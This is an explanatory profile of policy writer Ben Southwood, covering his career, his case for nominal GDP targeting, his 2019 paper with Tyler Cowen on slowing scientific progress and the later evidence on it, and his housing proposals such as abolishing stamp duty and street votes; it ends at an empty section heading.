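# Ben Southwood: career and main writings, from the Adam Smith Institute to Works in Progress

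## Education, posts and collaborators

Ben Southwood is a British policy researcher and editor who writes about economic growth, scientific progress, housing and transport. Early in his career he worked mainly at think tanks. He is now executive editor of Works in Progress, a magazine he helped found in 2020. His best-known writing is about whether science yields less than it used to for the same effort, and what Britain loses by making it so hard to build. He wrote nearly all of it with co-authors, several of whom have worked with him at successive institutions.

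### The Adam Smith Institute

Southwood studied philosophy, politics and economics at Lincoln College, Oxford, and then reported on economics for City AM, a London business newspaper. Both facts come from his HuffPost contributor biography, *Ben Southwood*, which dates from his early years in policy research, and neither has a firm date. He then worked for the Adam Smith Institute (ASI), a free-market, libertarian think tank in London, where he was head of macro policy, working on how central banks should steer the economy. He later became head of policy and head of research, apparently in that order. As head of research, he oversaw the institute's research papers and strategy, according to his Royal Society of Arts (RSA) profile, *Ben Southwood*.

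Sources differ slightly on how long he stayed at the Adam Smith Institute. Policy Exchange, a later employer, says in its biography *Ben Southwood* that he was head of research and head of policy there for five years. The institute says in *Ben Southwood, Senior Fellow* that he edited its research for "almost five years".

Southwood was already head of research in October 2015, when the institute publicised his City AM column, *Is Labour right to abandon support for Osborne's fiscal charter?*, in which he answered no. The newspaper's archive of his articles, *Ben Southwood*, still lists him in the post on 2 November 2016. Guido Fawkes, a political gossip site, reported, apparently in December 2018, that another "former head of research", Sam Dumitriu, had left that October. So Southwood gave up the job between November 2016 and October 2018, and if the five years cover his whole stay, he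 arrived between late 2011 and late 2013.

Sam Bowman, Southwood's most frequent collaborator, was the institute's executive director. Cato Unbound's *Sam Bowman* describes a programme of "pragmatic free market policies" to raise growth and help the poor, and lists immigration and housing among his interests. Bowman also co-founded a think tank called the Entrepreneurs Network, according to Bennett School's *Sam Bowman*. He and Southwood later wrote two essays on building restrictions, *The housing theory of everything* (2021) and *Foundations* (2024), each with a third author.

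Housing was not yet Southwood's main subject, and his newspaper columns in these years ranged widely. In August 2016 he called for an end to the ban on standing at football grounds and argued that the gender pay gap reflects men's and women's choices more than discrimination. On 2 November he argued that young people should forget about ever buying a home unless something changed, because "there is simply not enough housing to go round".

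### Nominal income targeting

That was monetary policy, and in particular the question of what the Bank of England should aim at. The Bank has a target of 2 per cent inflation: it sets interest rates, and at times buys bonds, so that prices rise by about that much a year. Southwood wanted it to target nominal gross domestic product (nominal GDP, or nominal income) instead. This is the total amount of spending in the economy, counted in the money of the day with no correction for rising prices. Its growth is roughly the sum of two parts:

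growth in nominal GDP ≈ growth in real output + inflation

A nominal GDP target fixes the combined growth of real output and prices, rather than inflation alone, and leaves the split between them to the market. With a target of 5 per cent, inflation should be about 2 per cent if real output grows by 3 per cent. If output grows by only 1 per cent, the Bank accepts inflation of 4 per cent.

Inflation targets and nominal GDP targets can call for different responses to economic shocks. If higher oil prices push inflation up to 4 per cent and cut real growth to 1 per cent, a central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target should, on a strict reading, raise interest rates while the economy is already slowing. A bank with a 5 per cent nominal GDP target has met its target and does nothing. If output instead falls by 4 per cent while inflation stays at 2 per cent, the inflation target gives no signal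 to act, but nominal GDP growth is seven points below target.

In a comment on *Sound Money*, a paper by the economist Anthony J. Evans, Southwood argued that the Bank of England had already given up its inflation target in practice. The comment appears in an undated Adam Smith Institute press release, *BoE must abandon inflation targeting to avoid another banking crisis*, which gives his title as head of research, suggesting the mid-2010s. After oil price shocks, he argued, the Bank had "looked through" inflation that was too high and then inflation that was too low, for dozens of months on end. He wrote that it should therefore give up the target in law as well and adopt a simple goal that markets could understand and plan around. Evans also proposed scrapping the Bank's rate-setting committee and eventually letting private banks issue their own notes, but Southwood's comment backs only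 the change of target.

He judged the Bank's monthly decisions by the same standard. In the Adam Smith Institute's *Ben Southwood is Featured in City AM*, he approved of a decision to leave policy unchanged because nominal GDP growth was "just about where we'd want it" and wages were rising by only 1.4 per cent a year. In another comment under the same job title, the Adam Smith Institute's *Ben Southwood is quoted in City AM*, he called spending growth since the financial crisis "anemic" and said nominal GDP growth was still below its long-term trend. The two remarks seem inconsistent, but without dates it is hard to tell whether the economy had changed between them. On 15 September 2016, City AM asked whether ultra-loose monetary policy endangered financial stability. Ros Altmann, a former pensions minister, argued that it did, and the paper's two-sided format meant that Southwood argued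 the opposite.

Senior central bankers were also discussing the idea. In December 2012 Mark Carney, about to become governor of the Bank, had suggested that a nominal GDP target might suit an economy in a slump with interest rates already low, as The Independent reported. The Bank's deputy governor, Charlie Bean, responded in a speech on 27 February 2013, which the Bank summarised in *Nominal income targets* (2013). Southwood sent an article about the speech to Scott Sumner, the American economist who had done most to promote the policy. Sumner replied the same day in *Bean on NGDPLT*, a post on his blog, The Money Illusion.

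Bean had three main worries. Statisticians revise nominal GDP more than inflation, which makes it harder to hold the Bank to account. Households would find the target harder to understand. And a commitment to make up lost ground after a slump would mean spells of higher inflation and long periods of very low interest rates, which might feed a bubble. Sumner replied that the Bank could target its forecast, so later revisions would not matter; that people understand "income" much better than "inflation"; and that very low rates are a sign that money has been too tight, which steadier spending would have prevented. On the second point, Southwood cited evidence that under half the population can say who sets the base interest rate. This undercuts the idea that the public follows the present system, but does little to show that they would follow a different one. Sumner's first answer seems the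 weakest, because Parliament would have to judge the Bank partly on its own predictions.

The Bank still had its 2 per cent target in March 2025, when the economist Damian Pudner made the case for nominal GDP targeting again in The Spectator Australia (2025) and in a paper for another free-market think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs.

### Emergent Ventures and progress studies

Southwood next turned to science, with a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme for high-risk, high-reward ideas that the economist Tyler Cowen created in 2018. Cowen teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and is faculty director of its Mercatus Center, a research institute. He named the first recipients on 7 November 2018. *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort* (2018), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, lists Southwood as a "public intellectual from England"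 with a grant to research why progress in science has slowed. In November 2019 Cowen and Southwood published a paper on that question, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* Southwood has been part of three Emergent Ventures grants in all, but it is less clear what the other two funded.

The paper belongs to what its participants call progress studies, a loose movement of writers and researchers who ask what causes scientific and economic progress and how to speed it up. Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed the name in a 2019 magazine essay. By November 2019 Cowen had separate grant funding for the field. The recipients, listed in Marginal Revolution's *Progress Studies tranche of Emergent Ventures* (2019), show how broadly he saw it. They were an anonymous economic historian, a scholar of social change at King's College London and Jason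 Crawford, who blogs about the benefits of growth and industry.

Between the Adam Smith Institute and his next think tank, Southwood advised public sector clients at KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. The start and end dates of that job are uncertain.

### Policy Exchange, Create Streets and the turn to housing

He then joined Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London with close ties to Conservative politicians, as head of housing, transport and urban space. In his view the three "inherently move together in lockstep", so a policy for one has to be a policy for all. His reports there covered road pricing, the planning system's role in cutting carbon emissions and, in *Strong Suburbs* (2021), a way for a street's residents to allow more building on it. He wrote *Strong Suburbs* with Samuel Hughes, who trained in philosophy, did research at Oxford and has since been a civil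 servant and a government adviser. Hughes was also the third author on *Foundations*.

*The housing theory of everything* had a third author, John Myers, who co-founded the campaign groups London YIMBY and YIMBY Alliance. YIMBY stands for "yes in my back yard", a reversal of the usual objection to new building.

Readers of all this work need some knowledge of how Britain decides what to build. Most new building needs planning permission, usually from the local council. The council publishes a plan for its area, but officials or elected councillors still judge each application separately, and they can weigh its looks, its traffic and the neighbours' objections. A builder who has followed the plan may therefore still be refused. In countries with strict zoning, a scheme that meets the written rules can normally go ahead.

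How much harm this does is disputed. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, points out that they approve about nine in ten applications, and blames the housing shortage on developers building slowly. A blog post on Southwood's Policy Exchange page rejects that view and argues that planning is the root cause. The approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out schemes that nobody thought worth submitting.

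On a podcast he presents with Bowman for Works in Progress, Southwood said they had both come to the subject through an interest in building and in why so many people oppose it near their homes. He suspected that ugliness was part of the answer. At Policy Exchange he had polled the public on hospital designs, and the rear of an eye hospital at Moorfields, with its hanging orange shards, was "by far the least popular". His guest was Nicholas Boys Smith, who chairs Create Streets, an organisation that designs and researches what it calls gentle density, meaning terraced houses and mansion blocks close enough together to support a shop and a bus route. Boys Smith agreed only in part. He cited a poll in which 2 per cent of Britons expected new development to improve a place, but he attributed that to distrust of developers and councils as much as to looks.

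By then Southwood was a former head of research at Create Streets. The organisation posted his profile, *Ben Southwood* (2021), on 19 October 2021 and last changed it on 18 August 2022. He probably left Policy Exchange in the summer or early autumn of 2021, since a blog post on his page there discusses the Chesham and Amersham by-election of that June. Create Streets now lists him among its fellows, most likely because he had moved to the magazine full time, although the profile's text still describes him as head of research.

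### Works in Progress

The magazine's early editors were Southwood, Bowman, Nick Whitaker and Saloni Dattani, a researcher with a doctorate in psychiatric genetics. The magazine began online in 2020 and publishes long essays on what it calls "new and underrated ideas to improve the world", including essays on railways, concrete and weight-loss drugs. The editors had other jobs for its first two years. Stripe acquired it in 2022, according to The Narrative's interview with Bowman, *Sam Bowman (Head of Publishing @ Stripe)*.

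When Works in Progress announced the move, it said that Whitaker, Southwood and Bowman would work on the magazine full time, and Dattani part time while she finished her doctorate. The editors said that they had editorial independence from Stripe and would generally avoid subjects in which it might have a direct interest, such as payments. This policy addresses the obvious conflict of interest but leaves a less direct one, because Stripe's co-founder helped to name progress studies and the magazine is one of the main places where people in that movement publish. However, the editors had held their views for years before Stripe started paying their salaries.

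The magazine is part of Stripe, as is Stripe Press, the company's book publisher. According to a 2025 job advertisement for the publishing team on the Base10 careers site, Stripe Press had sold more than 300,000 books in the previous year, and a print magazine with paid subscriptions would launch by the end of the year. The print edition now comes out every two months and costs $100 a year. It is available in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union, and includes columns, letters and illustrated explanations of technology as well as the essays.

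The staff has grown well beyond the original four. Bowman is editor in chief, and Pieter Garicano, who also writes a blog on Europe, is managing editor. The other editors include Hughes and the American journalist Virginia Postrel, who edited the libertarian magazine *Reason* from 1989 to 2000. Whitaker is no longer on the team page, which is undated and lists Southwood as executive editor. Other biographies, including the one in Works in Progress' *Our authors*, list him as a founding editor. His profile in Works in Progress' *About* also lists positions at his earlier workplaces, with a fellowship at Create Streets and senior fellowships at Policy Exchange and the Adam Smith Institute.

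## Whether scientific progress is slowing: the paper with Tyler Cowen

Southwood's main work on science is *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019), a survey with no new data. It compares measures of progress, from national output to wheat yields, to see whether they show the same trend. In a blog post of the same title announcing the paper, Cowen (2019) wrote that the answer is mostly yes, with a "gleam of optimism" from global figures.

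### From GDP to total factor productivity

Cowen and Southwood start with economic output because it reflects how useful ideas are in practice. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flapping flying machine in 1485, and it had essentially no effect. The heavy mouldboard plough was a duller invention, but it let farmers work the hard soils of northern Europe and feed many more people. The plough therefore ranks higher by output, though a historian who counted brilliant ideas might favour the flying machine.

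Growth in inflation-adjusted GDP, the usual measure of output, has slowed in rich countries. For the United States, Cowen and Southwood cite the economist Robert Gordon, who puts it at 3.2 per cent a year in 1970–2006 and 1.4 per cent in 2006–16. They suspect that the true slowdown is worse, because GDP leaves out unpaid work at home. Such work was worth about 37 per cent of GDP in 1965 and 23 per cent in 2017, so some measured growth came from women moving from unpaid to paid work.

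GDP is still a poor guide to science, since a country can be rich for other reasons. Norway's GDP per head is typically 20–30 per cent above that of Sweden and Denmark. All three draw on the same scientific knowledge, but Norway has more oil. Cowen and Southwood therefore turn to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth left over after growth in labour, capital and land is accounted for:

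TFP growth = output growth − the growth that extra land, labour and capital contribute

In their example, output grows by 10, and land, labour and capital contribute 3 each. TFP growth is the remaining 1. Economists hope this remainder reflects new ideas, but nobody observes it directly, and any mistake in the other numbers ends up in it. If statisticians put capital's contribution at 2.5 instead of 3, measured TFP growth would rise from 1 to 1.5.

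The American figures, which they take mostly from Cowen's book *The Complacent Class*, run as follows.

| Period | US TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | Well over 2%, and over 3% in some years |
| 1948–1973 | About 2% |
| 1973–1995 | About 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 2% or more at times |
| Since the financial crisis | Well below 1% |

Elsewhere in the paper they put recent TFP growth at between 1 and 1.5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. Either figure is lower than growth in the mid-twentieth century. The pattern also matches Gordon's view that technological progress peaked in the early twentieth century, when electricity, cars, antibiotics and clean water reached ordinary households.

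### What TFP leaves out

Cowen and Southwood think TFP is probably the best economic measure of scientific progress, but they see many problems with it. One is that firms and households can take decades to adopt an invention, so the output gains of 2018 may come from what someone learned in 2004, or even 1983.

Another problem with using total factor productivity (TFP) to measure scientific progress is that many discoveries increase the supply of labour, capital or land. A better painkiller lets more people go to work, and statisticians record more labour. A new way of finding oil shows up as more oil. If a hospital buys its surgeons augmented reality glasses, the accounts show higher investment, though the glasses are useful because of the idea built into them. TFP is best at measuring improvements such as a factory finding a cleverer way to combine the workers and machines it already has.

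The spread of old ideas also makes TFP a less reliable measure of scientific progress. If a consultant teaches a badly run firm management methods that its rivals have used for years, output and measured TFP rise even though nobody has discovered anything.

These faults would matter less if their size were constant, because a measure that is always too low by the same amount still shows a change in trend. Cowen and Southwood admit that the faults may have grown. Societies now invest more in education and in intangible capital such as software, so a growing share of new ideas may be hidden in the figures for labour and capital. They answer that GDP growth has also fallen, and GDP includes the effects of new ideas whether statisticians attribute them to labour, capital or productivity. This addresses the problem of misattributed ideas, but it does not show that slower scientific progress caused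 the fall in GDP growth.

Cowen and Southwood are more confident in rejecting the claim that free online services hide the real gains. Most people pay for access to these services through phones and broadband, much as diners pay once for an unlimited buffet. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh valued free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of American GDP. The productivity slowdown has left GDP about 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the whole technology sector made up only 7.7 per cent of the economy in 2004. The slowdown also began in 1973, long before the web. Older statistics undercounted gains too, since the price of early penicillin did not reflect the lives it saved. Undercounting could therefore explain the slowdown only if it had become worse.

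### Chips, crops and lifespans

Direct counts of scientific activity look excellent. The number of scientists is growing by over 4 per cent a year, and by one estimate the volume of scientific work doubles about every nine years. Cowen and Southwood treat these figures mainly as measures of the resources going into science. If the world spends far more on research, it should get more back, and they ask whether it does.

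The strongest evidence that it does not, in their view, is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their central measure is simple:

research productivity = percentage growth in a technology or economy ÷ number of researchers

Doubling the density of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors find that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

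Whether scientific progress appears to be slowing depends a lot on whether growth is measured in percentages. A steady percentage gain is a growing absolute gain, so a field can add more each year than the year before and still appear less productive if it has hired more researchers. Economists have good reason to use percentages, since living standards compound, but a fall in research productivity on this measure does not mean that researchers are discovering less in total.

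Crops show the same pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, while the number of researchers working on corn and soybeans has risen more than 23-fold. Output per researcher has fallen by about 3.7 per cent a year. Another study found that between 1961 and 2008 yields never improved, stagnated or collapsed on 24–39 per cent of the land growing maize, rice, wheat and soybeans. Yields of the main cereals are rising by 0.9–1.6 per cent a year, but by some estimates they would have to rise by 2.4 per cent a year to feed the world in 2050.

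American life expectancy at birth rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 years per decade after 1950. It fell in 2015 and 2016, and Cowen and Southwood connect the fall with drug abuse and suicide. They conclude that medical progress was too slow to outweigh those deaths, though they do not count the deaths as science going backwards.

Progress had slowed even in computing, arguably the most dynamic sector. Between 1974 and 2011, memory chip prices generally fell by 17–45 per cent a year. Between 2011 and 2016, the yearly change ranged from a fall of 13.6 per cent to a rise of 2.3 per cent.

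### Why they think Bloom and his co-authors go too far

Cowen and Southwood accept that research productivity is falling but doubt that it has fallen by a factor of 41. Researchers' wages have not dropped as one might expect from such a large fall, and no other measure in their survey looks nearly as bad. They suggest several reasons why the estimate may be too high.

Many people whom statisticians count as researchers spend much of their time on teaching and paperwork, or on questions that interest them but have no practical use. More scientists may now be fitting existing ideas to particular products, which firms will pay for even if it adds little to general knowledge. Causation may also run partly the other way, with firms hiring more scientists to make up for managers who have become worse at raising productivity. Finally, Bloom and his co-authors can only follow fields that have existed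 for decades, which excludes newer ones such as research on running a social network.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they seem. If scientists spend their days on paperwork, society is still getting less from each scientist it pays for, and Cowen and Southwood concede that bureaucracy is itself a sign of the slowdown. The argument from wages also looks weak. A 1 per cent improvement is worth much more in a large economy than in a small one, so employers might keep paying well for smaller percentage gains. The point about new fields is better, but Cowen and Southwood acknowledge that if those fields were making up for the old ones, growth in the whole economy should not have slowed.

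They also list signs that research now takes more work. Doctorates take longer, teams are larger and inventors are older when they first succeed. In physics, chemistry and medicine, the average wait between a breakthrough and its Nobel Prize has grown from 15 years to 25. They take this as evidence of too much bureaucracy, which people could in principle fix. The evidence fits equally well with an explanation that would be harder to fix, that researchers have more to learn before they can add to what is known.

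### Totals, and what might restart growth

Nearly all the bad news so far concerns growth rates in rich countries, or output per person or per researcher. Totals look much better, partly because there are more people and poor countries have been catching up. World output has been growing by 3–4 per cent a year, faster than Europe or America typically managed in the nineteenth century. Inventions also spread faster than they used to. Railway freight took an average of 69 years to reach other countries, mobile phones took 14 and the internet took 6. Cowen and Southwood also say that world GDP rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion, but those figures probably include inflation, since growth of 3–4 per cent a year would increase output only four- to seven-fold in fifty years.

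Cowen and Southwood argue that China's growth can partly count as scientific progress, though most economists would call it only catching up. They reason that China's leaders must have learned something new about how to reform an economy, because few Western advisers had described the path China took and no other country has copied it with the same success. This is a fair point about knowledge, but it works as a defence of science only if "science" is given a broader meaning than usual, which they admit many people will not accept.

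Cowen and Southwood conclude that there is "good and also wide-ranging evidence" of a slowdown, and name eight areas: productivity growth, TFP, GDP growth, patents, researcher productivity, crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips. Growth in the aggregates, meanwhile, is healthy. Some of the eight overlap, since economists calculate TFP from output, and Bloom's figures for researcher productivity draw on chips and crops. Earlier in the paper, Cowen and Southwood call the patent evidence inconclusive, because firms now have more reason to patent whatever they have.

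Southwood and Cowen do not expect the productivity slowdown to end soon. On one interpretation of the data, they write, a new general purpose technology "might be required to kickstart economic growth once again". A general purpose technology is a breakthrough on which many later inventions build. Fossil fuels, for example, led to electrification and the car. On this theory, growth is fast while people are finding new uses for the technology and slows as the best uses run out. Southwood and Cowen are not committed to the theory, and they cite as evidence against it that watchmaking and safety at sea improved greatly during the Industrial Revolution without much help from coal.

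In a footnote, Cowen and Southwood mention that artificial intelligence is "sometimes another candidate" for the next such technology. Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author, returned to the question in an article in the summer of 2026. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without seeming to change the long-run rate. One reason is that the slowest step limits the whole process, so very cheap software does little for a firm waiting for land or energy. In 2026 AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but given the delays that Cowen and Southwood describe, discoveries like these could take years to affect TFP.

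### Noah Smith's objections and Matt Clancy's evidence

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Answering the Techno-Pessimists (complete)* (2021), objected first to the use of life expectancy. He argued that it had stalled almost only in the United States, while other rich countries with the same medicines kept improving, so the cause was probably not technology. The earlier gains also came largely from saving babies and young children, which cannot be repeated once infant deaths are rare. Smith calls the slower progress since then "mission accomplished". Cowen and Southwood had compared two half-centuries and cited British data too, so their case does not rest only on the recent American stall. But they also say that the first improvements came from falling infant mortality, which makes the drop from 3.8 years to 1.8 weak evidence about science.

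Smith's objection to TFP is more damaging. Regulation, an ageing population, weaker competition and a shift of spending from goods to services can all slow TFP growth even if invention continues at the same pace, as can housing restrictions that keep workers out of the most productive cities. Southwood later argued that limits on building hold back growth, and if he is right, part of the TFP slowdown is not due to slower scientific progress. Smith also cites work by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, who found that past TFP trends are a poor guide to the next ten years. Forecasters who relied on them would have missed the slowdown of the 1970s and the recovery of the 1990s.

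Other evidence comes from science itself and avoids the problems of TFP. In *TiB 218*, an issue of his newsletter, Matt Clifford lists Cowen and Southwood's paper among the sources he usually gives people who doubt the slowdown, but suggests that a survey by the economist Matt Clancy might be the definitive one. Clancy found that Nobel committees reward increasingly old work. Before the 1970s about nine in ten prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old, and by 2015 only about half were. New papers are less likely to become some of the most cited in their field, the range of topics has stopped growing, and both scientists and inventors cite less recent work. Each trend has other possible explanations, such as an ageing workforce that prefers the papers it grew up with, but together they are better evidence about science than GDP is.

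Clancy claims that a discovery of a given size now takes more effort, which is compatible with steady progress as long as the effort keeps growing. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, makes a similar distinction about Bloom and his co-authors, whose findings are narrower than their title. They find less growth per researcher, which could mean that ideas are harder to find or that universities and funding agencies have become worse at finding them. Cowen and Southwood lean towards the second explanation, but their data cannot distinguish between the two.

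### The dispute over disruptive science

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk seemed to supply much stronger evidence. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the consolidation-disruption (CD) index, which uses citations to judge whether a work replaced what came before it. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the work but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), Park and his co-authors reported that the index fell by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

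Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged this in *Nature* on 12 August 2026. If a database lists no references for a paper, a single later citation gives the paper the maximum disruption score of 1, because no later work can be recorded as citing those references too. The Economist reports that the original data included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, most of them for this reason. When Holst's team checked random samples, 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older work, so the past looked more disruptive than it was. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where Holst works, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The title of the *Nature* article says only that the errors "can partially drive" the decline.

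Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in *Nature* on the same day. In an earlier version, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had applied the critics' dataset, metric and exclusions and still found highly significant declines. With millions of papers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more than its significance. INSEAD, Park's business school, says the remaining decline equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It adds that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references that the data could have missed.

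Alexander Petersen and colleagues made a separate criticism of the index itself in 2025. They argued that as more work is published there is more to cite, which lowers the average score even if science has not changed. After reanalysing the data, they found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. In October 2026, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as not fully resolved, with signs of a possible compromise. Cowen and Southwood wrote before any of this and do not rely on Park's result, but for now the 90 per cent fall is not reliable support for their paper.

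### American productivity since 2019

Their economic forecast is easier to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts American TFP growth at 1.0 per cent a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6 per cent in 2007–19 but only about half the rate of 1948–73. Much of the improvement came in 2021. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the St. Louis Fed, shows TFP rising by 3.9 per cent that year, as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and falling by 1.1 per cent in 2022. It then grew by 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 per cent in the next three years. Growth averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022–25, hardly better than before the pandemic, although leaving out 2022 raises the average to 1.3.

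Output per hour worked has done better. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew by 2.2 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947. Cowen and Southwood were therefore too gloomy about labour productivity, at least in the United States. But this measure includes the effect of giving workers more equipment, so it is a weaker guide to new ideas than TFP, which has not clearly left the low range that worried them.

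## Proposals on housing, property tax and transport

### Stamp duty

The first of Southwood's main housing proposals was to abolish stamp duty land tax, which people pay when they buy a home. He made it in the Adam Smith Institute's *Beyond the Call of Duty*, which came out on 30 October 2017, the date of Reynard's *Abolish stamp duty, says leading think-tank* (2017), three weeks before a Budget. The Institute's press release, *New report sets out why the UK should abolish Stamp Duty*, names Southwood, then still head of research, as the author, but his later Institute profile lists it among the reports he edited.

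Only people who move pay the tax, and the rate rises steeply with the price. Suppose moving to a smaller house is worth £10,000 to a retired couple, but the tax on buying it is £15,000. They stay where they are, the Treasury collects nothing, and a family looking for a larger house has one fewer to choose from. The tax can also outweigh the gain from a better job in another city.

Southwood put the damage from stamp duty at 75p for every £1 raised, which would make it about four times as harmful as income tax and eight times as harmful as VAT. The 75p comes from an Australian government review of a similar tax. On the £12 billion a year that Britain was raising, that is a loss of £9 billion, which the press release rounds up to "as much as £10bn". He wanted to replace the revenue with higher council tax on the most expensive homes. In the long run, he wanted to merge council tax and business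 rates into one charge of about 20 per cent of what a property could earn in rent, so the owner of a home that could rent for £15,000 a year would pay £3,000.

Stamp duty was still in force eight years later. Governments had tried temporary "holidays", which Tax Policy Associates' *Stamp duty* calls counter-productive, and relief for first-time buyers, which it calls ineffective. By November 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, supported abolishing the tax on main homes, and Marchong (2025) welcomed her decision in *Stamp duty is a bad tax*. A later report, the Adam Smith Institute's *Stamped Out*, forecasts that this would add nearly £20 billion a year to economic activity, including £12.9 billion from construction. The construction figure looks optimistic, because builders can build more homes only where councils permit them. Elsewhere a tax cut is likely to raise prices, as past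 cuts did according to Tax Policy Associates.

### Strong Suburbs and street votes

Southwood regarded the shortage of new homes as a bigger problem than stamp duty. In *Hurrah for Sajid Javid and his planning reforms*, an undated Adam Smith Institute comment, he called for more terraces and mansion blocks, and for building on "a small fraction of the Green Belt", the protected land around big cities. *Strong Suburbs* proposes building in existing suburbs instead of on the green belt. Policy Exchange published it on 17 February 2021, according to Sharman's *Think tank calls for a 'street votes' approach in the suburbs* (2021).

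*Strong Suburbs* (Hughes and Southwood, 2021) starts from the gap between what homes cost to build and what they sell for. It gives the example of a 1950s bungalow in north Oxford, on sale for £800,000. Two town houses would fit on the plot and cost perhaps £1.8 million in total to build. Similar houses nearby were selling for £2 million each, so the gain would be £1.4 million after paying for the bungalow. Owners rarely apply to do this because they expect a refusal. Their neighbours have good reason to object, since they would put up with the noise, the shade and the competition for parking and get nothing in return.

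Hughes and Southwood propose giving permission to the whole street at once. Every plot then becomes more valuable, so even owners who never build can sell later at a higher price. They compare this to the great estates of Victorian London, where a single landowner bore the costs of denser building and collected the extra rent. They cite Fitzroy Road in Primrose Hill as a modern precedent. Neighbours there applied together to add roof storeys, and Camden Council agreed on condition that they all build identical ones at the same time. In 2012 every household signed a joint contract to do so.

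Under street votes, residents of ten homes, or 20 per cent of residents if that is more, could submit a plan for their stretch of road between two junctions. An appendix gives the percentage as 10 rather than 20. Very short streets would need a larger share, and on streets with five or fewer homes, all of them would have to join in. The plan would have to set the number of floors, how much of each plot owners may build on, and what the fronts should look like. If it also included full drawings of the sides that face the public, any building that matched them would get permission automatically.

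The council then holds a vote. Everyone on the street's electoral roll can take part, including tenants, and each business has one vote, but landlords who live elsewhere have none. The plan passes if it meets all three conditions:

- at least 60 per cent of votes cast are in favour;
- someone from at least half of the households votes;
- at least half of the households that vote include someone in favour.

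The required majority, which Hughes and Southwood describe as high, is counted only among those who vote. On a street of 40 homes with one voter in each, 12 votes in favour would be enough if 20 people voted. If a plan fails, the street must wait three years to vote again.

The maximum height depends on how densely populated the area already is.

| Residents per hectare | Maximum storeys |
|---|---|
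| Fewer than 20 | 2 |
| 20–60 | 3 |
| 60–120 | 4 |
| More than 120 | 5 |

A street could add one more storey set back from the front, or two where the limit is four or five storeys, and a basement except in the least dense areas. Owners could extend backwards by up to a quarter of the distance to the boundary with the next street's properties. Listed buildings, anything built before 1918, undeveloped green belt land and national parks are excluded.

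Neighbours on other streets get a right to light. New buildings must stay below an imaginary slope that rises from the neighbour's boundary, and the slope is shallower to the south, where a building blocks more sun:

maximum angle = 35° + x/9

Here x is the number of degrees away from due south, up to 90. To the north the limit is always 45°. A new building ten metres from the boundary could therefore be about 7 metres high if it stood due south of the neighbour and 10 metres if it stood to the north. Neighbours could waive the limit, perhaps for a payment. If a building rises above a 30° slope and lowers the value of a neighbour's home, the owner who builds it must offer that neighbour 150 per cent of the loss.

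People on the street itself have less protection. The owners of a pair of semi-detached houses must both agree before either can build. A landlord whose building has had a tenant in the past two years must either get the tenant's consent, pay them a year's rent, or let them live there rent-free for a year.

Councils would receive capital gains tax on the increase in value and 30 per cent of the stamp duty when a property next changed hands, to pay for schools, surgeries and transport. Southwood had wanted to abolish stamp duty little more than three years earlier.

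### A street in New Barnet

Hughes and Southwood test their calculations on a cul-de-sac of 26 post-war bungalows in New Barnet, north London, within 15 minutes' walk of a railway station and a Tube station. They assume that residents vote for as much floor space as the rules allow, with three storeys, a roof storey and a basement.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Sale of 21,000 square metres at £6,000 each | 126 |
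| Building costs and finance at £2,700 per square metre | −57 |
| Present value of 26 bungalows at £530,000 each | −14 |
| Housing everyone elsewhere for a year | −0.7 |
| **Increase in value** | **54** |
| Capital gains tax at 18%, for the council | −10 |
| **Left for the owners** | **44** |

That is about £1.7 million per bungalow, which explains why Hughes and Southwood expect some streets to vote yes. It also involves far more building than "gentle intensification" suggests, since floor space would rise from 2,500 to 21,000 square metres. If the new homes were of average size, 85 square metres, there would be nearly 250, or about 200 per hectare. Hughes and Southwood put Pimlico, one of the densest parts of London, at around 175. Building larger houses would reduce the number of homes but not the amount of building. Elsewhere in the report, what appears to be the same street has new homes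 worth £140 million and building costs of £45 million, so the figures are rough.

They estimate 110,000 extra homes a year nationally for 15 years. They took a random sample of postcodes, worked out what the rules would allow on each property, and assumed that building goes ahead wherever the owner makes at least £500 per square metre. The estimate doesn't account for how residents would vote, and the authors admit that many streets would vote no despite the profit.

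### Whether residents would agree

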